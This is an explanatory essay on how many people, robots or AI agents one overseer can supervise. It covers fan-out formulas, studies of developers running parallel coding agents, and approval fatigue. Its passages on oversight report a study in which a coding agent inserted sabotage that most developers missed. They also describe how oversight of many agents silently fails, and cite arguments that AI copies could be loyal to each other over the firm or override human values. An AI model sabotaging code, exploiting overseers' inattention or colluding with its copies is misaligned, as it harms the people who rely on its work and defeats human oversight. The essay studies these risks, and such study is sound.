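The best recent figures for managers in general come from the polling company Gallup. Harter's *Span of Control* reports that the average American manager had 10.9 direct reports in 2024 and 12.1 in 2025, nearly 50% more than in 2013. The median stayed at five or six, close to the number Urwick recommended. About two-thirds of managers have fewer than ten people, but the 13% with 25 or more pull the average up.

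Gallup's evidence on how large teams affect staff is mixed. In its analysis of 92,252 teams, engaged employees were more productive and less likely to leave than others in teams of up to 19 people, but in larger teams this depended on the industry. Managers' other duties also matter. Nearly all managers do some work of their own besides managing, and the median manager spends 40% of the week on it. Those who spent more than that were less engaged, increasingly so with larger teams. Those who spent less were more engaged than average whatever the size of their team.

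About 70% of employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week were highly engaged, regardless of team size, compared with 25% of the others. Contented employees may also remember their feedback more favorably, so the gap probably overstates the effect of feedback. Harter says the necessary conversation takes 15 to 30 minutes per employee, so weekly conversations would take three to six hours with 12 people and 12.5 to 25 hours with 50. A manager who spends 40% of a 40-hour week on other work has only 24 hours for all management tasks.

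In *The megamanager era*, Lichtenberg (2026) argues that when a manager's team doubles, coaching and mentoring are lost first, and the youngest employees lose the most. He cites a survey in which 75% of human resources leaders said their managers were already overwhelmed. The survey reports the opinions of people who don't do the managers' job, but productivity figures could easily miss the loss Lichtenberg describes, because untrained juniors become a problem only when the firm needs them as seniors.

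Some people are better at managing than others. In Gallup's data, managers who scored high on management talent stayed more engaged than others even with 25 or more subordinates and a lot of work of their own. In 1978, the economist Robert Lucas built a theory of firm size on such differences. In his model, people differ in managerial talent, and each manager's returns diminish as the workforce grows. The most talented run the largest firms, and people who would earn more as employees don't become managers. Suppose output equals the manager's talent multiplied by the square root of the number of workers. A manager with twice the talent will then find it profitable to employ four times as many people. Because small differences in ability can produce large differences in firm size, it makes little sense to look for one right span for all managers.

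### Does AI let managers supervise more people?

Lichtenberg attributes the recent growth in spans largely to AI, which can take over scheduling, summaries and progress reports. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025) adds that employees now put some of their questions to an AI instead of their manager. *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) offers some support for this. It used online résumés to estimate the number of layers in over 3,100 American public companies. The average was ten, and companies cut layers after adopting AI. But the résumés cover 2016 to 2023, so most of the evidence predates the current generation of AI.

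Firms themselves report a smaller role for AI. In APQC's *Still in Beta* (2026), a survey of software and technology organisations, nearly two-thirds said AI had little or no influence on their decisions about spans of control. A survey of 600 engineering leaders, quoted by O'Reilly, found that 29% had more direct reports than a year earlier. According to the survey, AI had raised expectations of these leaders without reducing the demands on their time.

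Meta went further than most companies. Lichtenberg reported in April 2026 that its new applied AI engineering division had 50 employees for each manager. *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026) reports that by September the company was asking some engineers in a key AI division whether they would like to lead teams again. Meta may have found that 50 employees were too many for one manager, though it may have reorganised for other reasons.

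Two recent theoretical papers give reasons why AI might widen spans less than companies hope. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) divides the time a manager spends on each subordinate into a routine part, which AI can shrink, and a part for consequential decisions that still need a person. If each subordinate takes a share *c* of the manager's time, the manager can supervise at most 1/*c* people. Suppose a manager can supervise ten people today and spends 10% of their time on each, with 8% going to routine work and 2% to decisions only the manager can make. If AI halves the routine part, the span rises to about 17. If AI eliminates it, the span reaches its limit of 50.

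Farach doesn't estimate how much time such decisions take, so the 2% is only for illustration. Under the theory, the decisions that belong in that part are choices between very different courses of action that nobody can easily try out before committing to one. If both courses are easy to try, the manager can have both done and compare the results, and AI can make that easier. Farach's limit also depends on each additional subordinate bringing more such decisions. If each project instead needed a fixed amount of judgement, however large, it would use up the manager's time but wouldn't limit the number of subordinates as AI improves.

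*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to predict that the span will narrow before it widens as AI improves. In the model, workers handle ordinary problems, experts handle those the workers can't solve, and the span is the number of workers per expert. AI does some of the work but makes convincing mistakes that a knowledgeable person has to catch. If a firm uses AI to do the workers' tasks, it soon needs fewer workers but about as many experts. If it uses AI to assist its workers or experts, it can hire less skilled workers, who at first bring the experts more problems. Once the AI is much better, it relieves the experts enough for each to support more people. Xu and colleagues therefore warn firms against removing managers early. The flatter companies in Ewens and Giroud's study don't obviously fit this prediction,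 but they adopted earlier forms of AI, and the study counts layers rather than spans.

### Reaching further through layers

A manager who can't supervise a thousand people directly can supervise ten who each supervise ten more, and so on. If every manager has a span of *s*, meaning *s* direct subordinates, the number of people *L* layers down is *s* to the power *L*, so a span of ten reaches 1,000 workers in three layers. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) points out that changing one span affects every layer below it. If the person at the top supervises five people instead of ten, and the other spans stay the same, the third layer has 500 workers.

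Narrower spans require more managers, and the organisation has to pay them. Meier and Bohte calculate that with a span of four, an organisation with 600 workers needs 202 supervisors in five layers, while with a span of five it needs 150 in four layers. Most of the saving is at the bottom, where most of the supervisors are. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* weighs these wages against the time that decisions take and finds that spans should generally widen towards the bottom, as Hamilton had advised. When only speed counts, the best span is the same at every level, which may be why armies vary their spans less than businesses do.

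Each layer of management also distorts instructions, because managers interpret them, leave things out and add their own priorities before passing them on. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1967 that this control loss limits the size of firms. Suppose each layer passes on a share *k* of its superior's intention, so that three layers pass on *k*³. If *k* is 0.9, about 73% of the intention reaches the 1,000 workers. If reports lose as much on the way back up, about 53% survives the round trip.

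A fourth layer would give the firm 10,000 workers, but only 66% of the intention would reach them. The firm would still get more done, since it would have ten times the workers and each would be only a tenth less useful. Its size is limited because it pays every worker a full wage. If a worker who carried out the whole intention would earn the firm 1.5 times that wage, then with three layers the average worker earns the firm 1.09 times the wage, which leaves a small profit before the managers' pay. With four layers the figure is 0.98, so the firm loses money on every worker.

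Williamson's model also helps with Simon's question about narrow spans and few levels. A span of 32 reaches slightly more than 1,000 workers in two layers instead of three. If *k* stays at 0.9, 81% of the intention arrives instead of 73%. But a superior with 32 subordinates has less time to explain things to each of them, so *k* probably falls. If it falls below about 0.85, the flatter firm does worse. Someone who knew *k* at different spans could work out the best structure, but it is hard to see how anyone would measure the share of an intention that survives.

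Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz replied in 1978 that control loss need not limit a firm's size. They argued that the limit depends on whether employees know when their superior is checking on them. Employees who know can stop working whenever nobody is watching. A middle manager who works 90% of the time also supervises only 90% of the time, so the people below work even less, and the loss compounds from layer to layer, as Williamson thought. If checks come without warning, and employees would lose enough pay if caught idle, they do best by working all the time. Supervisors then supervise the whole time too, and the firm can add layers without losing more effort at each one.

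Unannounced checks solve the problem of people who understand their instructions but don't want to follow them. They help much less with honest misunderstanding, which also lowers *k*. A middle manager who misunderstands what the superior wants will work hard at the wrong thing, carefully check that everyone below is doing the same, and find no problem.

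## How many machines or AI agents can one person supervise?

Writers on management never settled how many people one manager can supervise, partly because nobody could measure how much attention each subordinate takes. Robots are easier to study because a researcher can time how long a robot keeps making progress on its own and how long a person then takes to get it going again. Robotics researchers use these two times to estimate fan-out, the number of machines one person can keep working effectively.

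### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, explain the idea with a simple robot that drives in whatever direction a person chooses until it meets a rock or a tree, then stops and waits. Its neglect time, *NT*, is how long it can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Its interaction time, *IT*, is how long the person needs to bring its performance back up. Each robot takes up a share *IT*/(*NT* + *IT*) of the person's time, and the most robots the person can handle is the inverse of that share:

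*FO* = (*NT* + *IT*)/*IT* = *NT*/*IT* + 1.

The same calculation applies to AI agents. If an agent works alone for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, it takes up 5 of every 35 minutes of the overseer's time, so one person can supervise seven agents. While the overseer deals with one agent, the other six are working.

Starting more than seven agents gets no more work done if they stop and wait for attention. With 20, the default ceiling in Claude Code, the overseer needs 100 minutes to attend to each one once. At any moment about six are working, one has the overseer's attention and 13 are waiting. Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring fan-out by adding robots until performance stops improving. If the agents carry on without waiting, all 20 stay busy, but the overseer can still attend properly to only seven.

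Making robots more independent raises *NT*, but it can also raise *IT*. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders as statements in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but the orders would take so long to write that its owner would gain nothing. Writing a detailed specification for an AI agent can have a similar effect. If the specification takes one hour to write and lets the agent work for three hours, the fan-out is only four.

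Interaction time is also hard to observe, because the person spends most of it thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measured how long robots stayed active and how many a person could run, then calculated interaction time from the formula. Interaction time probably grows with the number of robots, since the person has to remember what each one is doing.

A robot can also perform well by the chosen measure while it is going wrong. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that drives at full speed towards its target but into a dead end. A person who sees this will step in long before the robot's measured performance drops. Someone overseeing an AI agent may have to read the agent's work to notice a similar problem.

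### Waiting and losing track

The basic formula assumes that somebody attends to each machine the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that machines spend waiting. A machine may wait in a queue because the person is busy with another one. It may also wait because the person hasn't noticed the problem. Researchers call this a loss of situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. With a waiting time of *WT*, the formula becomes

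*FO* = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1.

If each of the agents above waits 5 minutes before the overseer gets to it, the fan-out falls from seven to four. If the overseer then needs another 3 minutes to recall what the agent was doing, the fan-out falls to about 3.3. Cummings and Mitchell count this reorientation as part of the interaction time and couldn't measure it separately.

The experiment had 12 participants, nine of them with piloting experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences, in two sessions of 30 minutes. The easier session included seven events that required a change of plan, and the harder one included 13. Waits averaged 35 seconds when a problem was in a queue and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed it. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

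Including these waits lowered the predicted fan-out in the harder session by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The smallest reduction, 36%, was for the most automated version, which armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version flagged upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and Cummings and Mitchell judged that they weren't effectively controlling even the four they had.

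Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The formula also arguably counts queues twice, because a person who keeps one machine waiting is spending that time on another. But most of the waiting came from unnoticed problems, and that time isn't counted twice, because Cummings and Mitchell recorded it only when the operator wasn't doing anything else.

They also cite several studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. If each agent needs 5 minutes in every 35, seven agents would take up all of an overseer's time, five would take up 71%, and four would take up 57%. The practical number by this rule is therefore also four or five.

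### From one drone to twelve missiles

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared earlier simulation studies by the largest number of vehicles that one person had controlled. In every study, software kept the vehicles stable. The studies differed in who chose the route and who made decisions about the mission, such as which target to attack.

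| Vehicles | Route | Mission decisions | Most per person |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Small drones | Person | Person | 1 |
| Small drones with an autopilot | Software proposes, person approves | Person | 2 |
| Larger drones, three studies | Software proposes, person approves or vetoes | Software offers options, person approves | 4 to 5 |
| Search munitions | Software | Software proposes, person approves or vetoes | 8 |
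| Cruise missiles | Software | Software proposes, person approves | 12 |

The number rises as software takes over more of the work, as the formula predicts. However, the cruise missiles and search munitions travel fast and don't come back, so a person has little time to do anything with them except set a goal. This is part of the reason one person can supervise 12 of them.

A person may also be able to supervise more machines than they should. In most of these studies, experts watched the operators and judged whether their performance was acceptable. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a model, based on an experiment with combat drones, that assigned costs to fuel, missed targets and delays. It predicted that costs would be lowest with two to four drones and that performance would fall significantly beyond about five.

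Researchers disagree about whether the person should approve each action or only be able to veto it. Cummings and Mitchell got their best results with the veto. In experiments by Ruff and colleagues with up to four drones, people who had to approve each action performed better, understood the situation better and trusted the system more. Approval keeps people involved but takes more of their time, so it gets harder to sustain as the number of machines grows.

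The drones in an experiment were usually alike and didn't depend on each other, but AI agents on one project may be doing quite different jobs and changing the same files. Crandall and Cummings's *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* treats the number of robots as one of several connected choices, along with how much autonomy to give them and when to change it.

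### People running several coding agents

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on people supervising AI agents. Sixteen developers, nearly all fairly new to running agents in parallel, spent 20 minutes on each of two small apps. For one app they used only GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. For the other they also had ParallelPilot, a tool that plans which tasks can run together, records each agent's work and shows which agents need attention.

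With Copilot alone, the developers ran an average of 2.31 agents at their busiest moment and finished 4.19 of the six tasks. With ParallelPilot, they ran 3.25 and finished 5.69. The tasks probably limited these numbers, because two of them changed the same file and a third depended on the result of a fourth, so it made sense to run at most four at once. More experienced developers with a longer list of independent tasks might well have run more.

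With ParallelPilot, the developers did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The experiment left out reviewing the code and merging it into the project, so it shows how many agents people can keep busy but not how many agents' work they can check.

Practitioners report similar numbers. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers with much more experience of parallel agents, and eight of them usually ran three sessions at once. Their maximums ranged from three to eight, except for one developer who had given small, isolated problems to 20 agents in the cloud. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer, Kai, describes running three or four sessions and checking them when necessary. Kai returns to approving each action when the work affects other teams. Anthropic chose this example to promote its product. People who report how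 many agents they run also seldom know how many mistakes they missed.

The interviews also help explain why the numbers are so low. Several developers returned to an agent and found it had been waiting for an answer, which is the unnoticed waiting that Cummings and Mitchell measured. Most gave their agents tasks that didn't overlap. One developer who tried overlapping tasks spent more time reconciling the results than it would have taken to do the tasks one after another.

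Usage data cover far more people but in less detail. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn in Claude Code, from when it starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026. Turns at the 99.9th percentile lengthened from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. If a person spends half a minute on each 45-second turn, the fan-out is 2.5. If a 45-minute turn needs 5 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 10. The same person may therefore be able to run two agents on some kinds of work and ten on others.

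People also supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, because users most often interrupted to correct Claude or supply missing technical information. But a turn without approvals may last longer, giving the user more time to interrupt, and the data don't show how many problems users missed.

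### Keeping agents busy and judging their work

Long and colleagues cite an estimate that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those speeds, a person can't read everything that even one agent writes without falling behind, so overseers have to check selectively. One of the interviewees kept up by reading the agents' summaries and admitted, "I'm not looking at code."

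Letting agents work alone for longer raises the fan-out in the basic formula, but it also leaves more to check at the end. Suppose that checking takes *r* minutes for every minute the agent has worked. The fan-out is then

*NT*/(*IT* + *r* × *NT*) + 1.

The table shows the result when the agent needs 5 minutes of other attention and each minute of its work takes 12 seconds to check, so *r* is 0.2. These numbers are only illustrative.

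| Time the agent works alone | Fan-out without checking | Fan-out with checking |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 30 minutes | 7 | 3.7 |
| 1 hour | 13 | 4.5 |
| 4 hours | 49 | 5.5 |

The fan-out with checking can't exceed 1/*r* + 1, which is six here, however long the agents work alone. If the overseer reads every line at the fastest reading speed above and the agents write at the slowest writing speed, *r* is 3.5 and the limit is below 1.3. A longer run can also waste more work. If an agent misunderstands the task in the first five minutes of a four-hour run, it may build nearly four hours of work on the mistake.

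The value of *r* depends heavily on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contrasts mathematical proofs and formally verified code, which a computer can check, with open-ended research, which takes expensive human effort to judge. One person might run dozens of agents that prove theorems, but only two or three that write research proposals. Even with proofs, somebody has to check that the agents are proving the right theorem.

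Tomašev and colleagues want researchers to find out how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and "with an acceptably low error rate". The ParallelPilot experiment counted finished tasks, and the developers didn't have to review the code, so it doesn't answer that question. To answer it, researchers would need to hide known mistakes in the agents' work and count how many the overseer finds as the number of agents grows.

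Supervision gets harder still when agents start other agents. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, argue that delegation between agents weakens the operator's understanding of the system, adds to the supervisory load and leaves less time to step in. They conclude that having an operator present does not prove there is oversight. If an overseer starts four agents and those agents start 16 more, the overseer knows what the first four are for but has to work out why the other 16 exist before judging what they did.

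### How attention fails

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's recommendation without checking it. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a case from the Iraq war in which the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The operators had about 15 seconds to veto each decision and did not. Confusing displays and poor training also contributed.

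In an experiment cited by Long and colleagues, more than 100 developers worked with a coding agent that inserted sabotage into the code, and 94% of them failed to detect it. When a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% still accepted the malicious code. The researchers attributed most of the failures to developers hardly reviewing the code, and only 11% to trust developed through routine use.

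People also become less alert when they watch for something that rarely happens, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks and approved or refused the agent's actions. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

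Anthropic published these results to justify letting a second model screen actions in place of the user. People may also take more care with their own systems than the testers did with code they had no stake in. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start. Even so, 17% is a poor result for testers who had barely started.

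An overseer reaches that point much sooner with more agents. If each agent asks for permission five times every half hour, one agent takes five hours to make 50 requests, while ten agents take half an hour.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, which doesn't prove carelessness because most of the requests are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People may be more willing to read plans because they come up less often and offer a real choice. Many of the rejections, though, may reflect a change of mind rather than a mistake caught. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls careless clicking "approval fatigue". Gomes and McPeak, writing for the rival coding tool Cursor, also report that people stop reading carefully after enough requests. Both companies offer automatic screening as the remedy.

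Supervising AI may itself be tiring. Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers, and 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced "brain fry", or mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond their capacity (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026). Workers who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, reports that a high level of oversight was linked to 14% more mental effort, 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload.

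In *AI Overuse Can Cause Cognitive Fatigue in Workers*, Werner writes that workers with brain fry also reported 39% more major errors and 33% more decision fatigue. A survey can't show which came first, and demanding jobs may lead people to use more AI, make more errors and feel more tired. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* puts the rate of brain fry at 18% in software engineering and about 9% in management. Managers may be better at delegating, or may just have fewer agents to watch.

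The survey may also point to a limit. Workers felt more productive with up to three AI tools but less productive once they added a fourth, according to the radio station Fuego 102.9. That is close to the number of sessions developers usually run, but one tool can start many agents, and the survey measured how productive workers felt rather than how much they produced.

A person who stops doing a job and only supervises it may gradually lose the ability to tell good work from bad. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues list skill degradation among the costs of automation, but an hour-long drone experiment is too short to detect it. The 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed estimated that they did just 6.1% of their coding without AI. This is the clearest figure for coding, though it measures practice rather than skill. Six of the developers had more than ten years' experience, so they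 had learned to judge code by writing it themselves. Developers who start their careers by supervising agents will have had much less practice writing it.

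## Does copying managers remove the limit?

Firms have grown slowly, and overseers have handled only a few agents, because experienced people are scarce and have limited time. An AI model is software, so a company with one good AI manager could run a thousand copies of it by renting more computers. Some writers conclude that the Penrose effect would then disappear.

### The case for copying

The economist Robin Hanson worked out much of the argument long before AI could do a manager's job. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes "uploads", imagined workers made by scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer. An upload could copy itself, and the copy could start work at once because it wouldn't have to grow up or train for a profession. Money and politics would be the main limits on the number of workers. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) adds that a firm could train one such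 worker and copy it a million times, and that firms would usually copy whole teams together.

Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar case for AI models in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (January 2025). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee some 200,000 employees, so the company has about 30,000 middle managers. Patel argues that an AI version of Pichai could replace all of them with copies of itself, and that only the supply of chips would limit how much it could supervise. He is describing future AI that can do almost any human job, and is only "25% sure" that the picture is roughly right.

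Put in terms of Penrose's theory, the argument runs as follows:

1. Firms can grow only as fast as their experienced managers can plan the growth and absorb new people.
2. A firm can copy an AI manager together with everything it knows about the work and the firm.
3. The copies need hardly any time to settle in.
4. So a shortage of managers no longer limits growth.

The evidence that a lack of managers' time restricts a firm's growth is mixed, and copying managers doesn't help a firm that has too few customers. If a firm has plenty of orders and enough money for the chips, whether it can grow without limit depends on what the copies know and how soon they are useful.

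### What a copy knows

Penrose's managers were hard to replace because they had learned how their own firm and colleagues worked. Copying an upload preserves all of this knowledge because the scan includes its memories. Every copy of an AI model shares what the model learned in training, but what an agent has learned on a particular job is mostly in its context or saved files, which would have to be copied too.

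In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) doubted that models could learn a job in the way the argument requires, and called continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience, a huge bottleneck. Claude 4 Opus could rewrite transcripts of Patel's podcast, but it didn't improve over time or learn Patel's preferences, so Patel still hired a person for that work.

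Models have become far more capable since then, but the closest thing to Patel's copied manager is still a fork, a helper that starts with the lead agent's whole conversation. If a lead agent has spent a day learning why a project's database is oddly arranged, its fork starts with that information. This gives the fork a day's experience, whereas Penrose's managers had years of it.

In a theoretical chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Hitzig (2025) and a co-author argue that AI can write down local knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads. They also argue that AI lets decision-makers process more information, which makes central control more practical. If they are right, Penrose's claim that no manual could hold what managers know may matter less for AI firms.

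Hanson allowed for the effort of absorbing new workers. Each job is a little different, and in most jobs people learn mainly by watching and working with colleagues. Copying saves the most time when the new work closely resembles the old. A firm that has trained one upload to handle its contracts can copy it to handle more of them, but the first upload to run a new sales office still has to learn how.

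Many copies would also never gain experience of their own. In *The Age of Em*, most of the work is done by "spurs", copies that a worker makes for a short task and that end or retire when they finish it. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but the spurs lose the chance to learn from the task. Helper agents are much like spurs. In Penrose's account, the limit recedes because this year's recruits become next year's managers, but a helper that reports back and stops never becomes a manager. The firm gains experience only if the lead agent or a person keeps what the helper learned.

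### When copies diverge

Two copies are identical only until they start work. Suppose a firm copies its AI manager on Monday and has one copy negotiate with a supplier while the other runs the warehouse. By Friday, the first may have agreed to a delivery date the second doesn't know about. Both are as competent as the original, but they have to keep each other informed, as any two colleagues would. Ten copies make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, though most pairs will have no reason to talk.

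Patel's answer is to merge what the copies learn. A central AI would keep starting specialised copies and reabsorbing their experience through summaries, direct exchange of the models' internal representations, or changes to the central model. Patel expects this to nearly eliminate miscommunication. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a post that quotes him, includes the bolder prediction that once models can learn on the job as people do, combining the experience of all their copies might cause an intelligence explosion even without better algorithms.

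Current coding products merge only summaries, and fuller merging would take a lot of computation. If a thousand copies each read a million words a day, the central AI has to take in a billion words a day or rely on a selection. Patel concedes in a footnote that a narrow channel can be useful, because having to compress information turns it into insight. Unless complete merging takes little computation, the copies share general knowledge but know different things about the firm.

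### Does sameness replace trust?

Copies of one AI would know from the start what to expect of each other, as colleagues do after years of working together. Patel goes further and says that a firm run by copies would have no principal-agent problem, which arises when employees pursue their own aims instead of the owner's. This would help firms like the Indian textile companies, whose owners wouldn't delegate outside the family, because an owner who trusted one AI manager could use fifty copies of it.

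However, the owner needs a good reason to trust the manager being copied. If one of fifty human managers is dishonest, the other 49 can carry on and may even report the problem. Fifty copies of an AI manager with a hidden fault would all have that fault, and they may also be bad at noticing it in each other. Hanson mentions a milder version of this problem, that a large family of copies would think too much alike to do well in creative trades.

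Copies may also be loyal to each other rather than to the firm. In 1994 Hanson thought some families of copies might be very loyal while others fought constantly. The later book predicts that copies of one person will trust each other more than human families do, and that favouritism among them will be a bigger problem than it is in families now. Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, compares these groups to the strong family clans of farming societies. Clans cooperated well, but industrial economies had to suppress them so that people could change jobs and work fairly with strangers. For the same reason, Hanson expects firms to avoid relying on any one group of copies.

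Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups would coordinate extremely well, which might help solve global problems but would also increase the risk that they override human values.

Hanson and Shulman wrote about simulated people, and an AI model may feel no loyalty to its copies. Their arguments still show that copies can trust each other completely without giving the owner any reason to trust them.

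### The growth model with copied managers

In the simple model of firm growth, a firm with one manager for every 20 workers can grow by at most 25% a week. If AI managers can start and brief a new agent in four minutes instead of four hours, and the other numbers stay the same, the maximum rises to 1,500% a week. Because the firm can copy managers as fast as it adds workers, management doesn't limit its size, but shortages of chips, money or customers will.

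Suppose one human overseer must also give every agent an hour a week. AI managers can plan, assign and brief, but they can't provide this hour for the overseer. An overseer with 40 hours a week can oversee 40 agents, so the firm stops growing at 40 even if it can start new agents in a second. The AI managers need oversight too, so the 40 might be 38 workers and two managers.

The software does not enforce the hour, though. If the firm keeps growing, the overseer has less time for each agent. The overseer could instead keep giving 40 agents a week a full hour each and get to the rest in later weeks.

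| Agents | Overseer's time per agent each week | Time between one-hour checks of the same agent |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 40 | 1 hour | 1 week |
| 100 | 24 minutes | 2.5 weeks |
| 1,000 | 2.4 minutes | 25 weeks |
| 10,000 | 14 seconds | nearly 5 years |

These figures make oversight look easier than it is, because an agent can run day and night, or 168 hours a week. With 1,000 agents, the overseer's 2.4 minutes per agent may have to cover all 168 hours.

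Checking a few agents thoroughly works better with copies than with people, at least for faults the copies share. If a fault shows up in 5% of every agent's work, an overseer who checks 40 pieces of work a week has an 87% chance of seeing it that week, whether the firm has 100 agents or 10,000. A mistake that only one agent makes is much harder to find. The overseer's chance of checking that agent in a given week is 4% if there are 1,000 agents and 0.4% if there are 10,000.

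### Coordinating work and answering for it

In a human firm, the same managers coordinate the work and answer for it. Because they assign jobs and settle conflicts, they can usually explain what happened and correct mistakes. A firm that outgrows its managers therefore tends to stall. Recruits wait for instructions, orders go out late, and the owner can see that something is wrong.

With AI managers, one of these two capacities can grow without the other. Agents can divide up the work, combine the results and deliver them on time while the person responsible is months behind. The firm's capacity to coordinate grows with its computing power, but its capacity to answer for the work still depends on human hours. The owner also loses a warning sign, because output may keep rising after oversight has failed. The next section looks at measurements of whether large agent teams do keep producing.

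Agents may be able to coordinate without managers. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a system from Harvard's Kempner Institute in which agents bid for the chance to act and earn or lose virtual money according to what they contribute. Over time, they specialise. The researchers have used the system for tasks in mathematics, finance and hardware design. A person can set the rules of such a market without following any of the bids.

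Patel's essay describes the same separation from the shareholders' side. The AI managers would suddenly know everything about the firm, while the shareholders would know as much as they do now, "i.e. roughly nothing". Patel relies on profits and losses to correct a firm whose internal plans have gone wrong. But profits respond slowly, and a firm can make money for years from work that harms people other than its customers.

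### Human verification as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model around this gap. Every task has a cost to automate, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. It also has a cost to verify, which is

*w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is the time it takes for the true quality of the result to emerge, and *S* is the expert's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment can take years. Firms use agents for a task if that costs less than paying a person, and they have people verify the result if that fits their budget for checking. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "runaway risk zone".

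More computing power moves tasks into this zone because it makes them cheaper to automate without revealing errors any sooner. Automation also reduces people's experience, which in the model comes from practical work and deliberate practice. If people spend half as much time on these, their experience eventually halves, and verification costs twice as much at the same wage. Catalini and colleagues conclude that verification, rather than intelligence, will limit how much value agents produce.

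They also derive a cap on how much agent labour a firm should use:

*X* / ((1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*)).

Here *X* is the amount of unverified, misdirected work the firm will accept, *τ* is how closely the agents follow human intentions on a scale from 0 to 1, and *s* is the share of the agents' work that people can verify. Suppose the firm will accept one agent's worth of bad work and *τ* is 0.9. If people can verify 80% of the work, the cap is 50 agents. If they can verify only 50%, it falls to 20. The cap also rises when agents follow human intentions more closely, so it isn't purely a limit on human attention.

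Some work, such as a mathematical proof, is easy to verify even if nobody understands how the agent did it. Catalini and colleagues think a firm might eventually consist of one director with a swarm of agents and hardly any middle managers. In their scheme, though, experts still check the results and accept liability for them, so the director doesn't oversee the swarm alone.

Much of the conclusion follows from the assumptions. In the core model, computing power makes tasks cheaper to automate but not to verify, so a gap between the two is bound to open. An extension lets AI do the checking, which makes verification cheaper too. Catalini and colleagues then assume that AI checkers have many of the same blind spots as the agents they check, so the cheap checks create false confidence. That assumption is plausible, but researchers would have to measure how often checkers and agents miss the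 same errors.

Catalini and colleagues point out that someone who can judge one agent's output may not have time to judge a hundred agents', but their equations don't fully capture this problem. In their formula, the cost of verifying a task doesn't depend on the number of agents, so twice as many agents do twice as much verified work. Human time still matters because the firm needs both verified agent work and human steering to produce anything. If both count equally and agents do nearly all the measurable work, a hundred times as many agents raise the firm's effective labour only tenfold. The formal model therefore supports diminishing returns from adding agents rather than a fixed ceiling like the 40 above.

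### AI in knowledge hierarchies

In Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, a manager is someone who helps when workers get stuck. Each worker tries to solve one problem in each period. A worker with knowledge *z*, between 0 and 1, solves that share of problems and asks for help with the rest. Each request takes a share *h* of the manager's time, so the manager's span is

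1 / (*h*(1 − *z*)).

Suppose the period is a 40-hour week and each request takes two hours, so *h* is 0.05. If the workers can solve half their problems, the manager can support 40 of them. If they can solve 90%, the span is 200, and at 99% it is 2,000. Because managers handle only the problems workers can't solve, the span grows without limit as workers improve.

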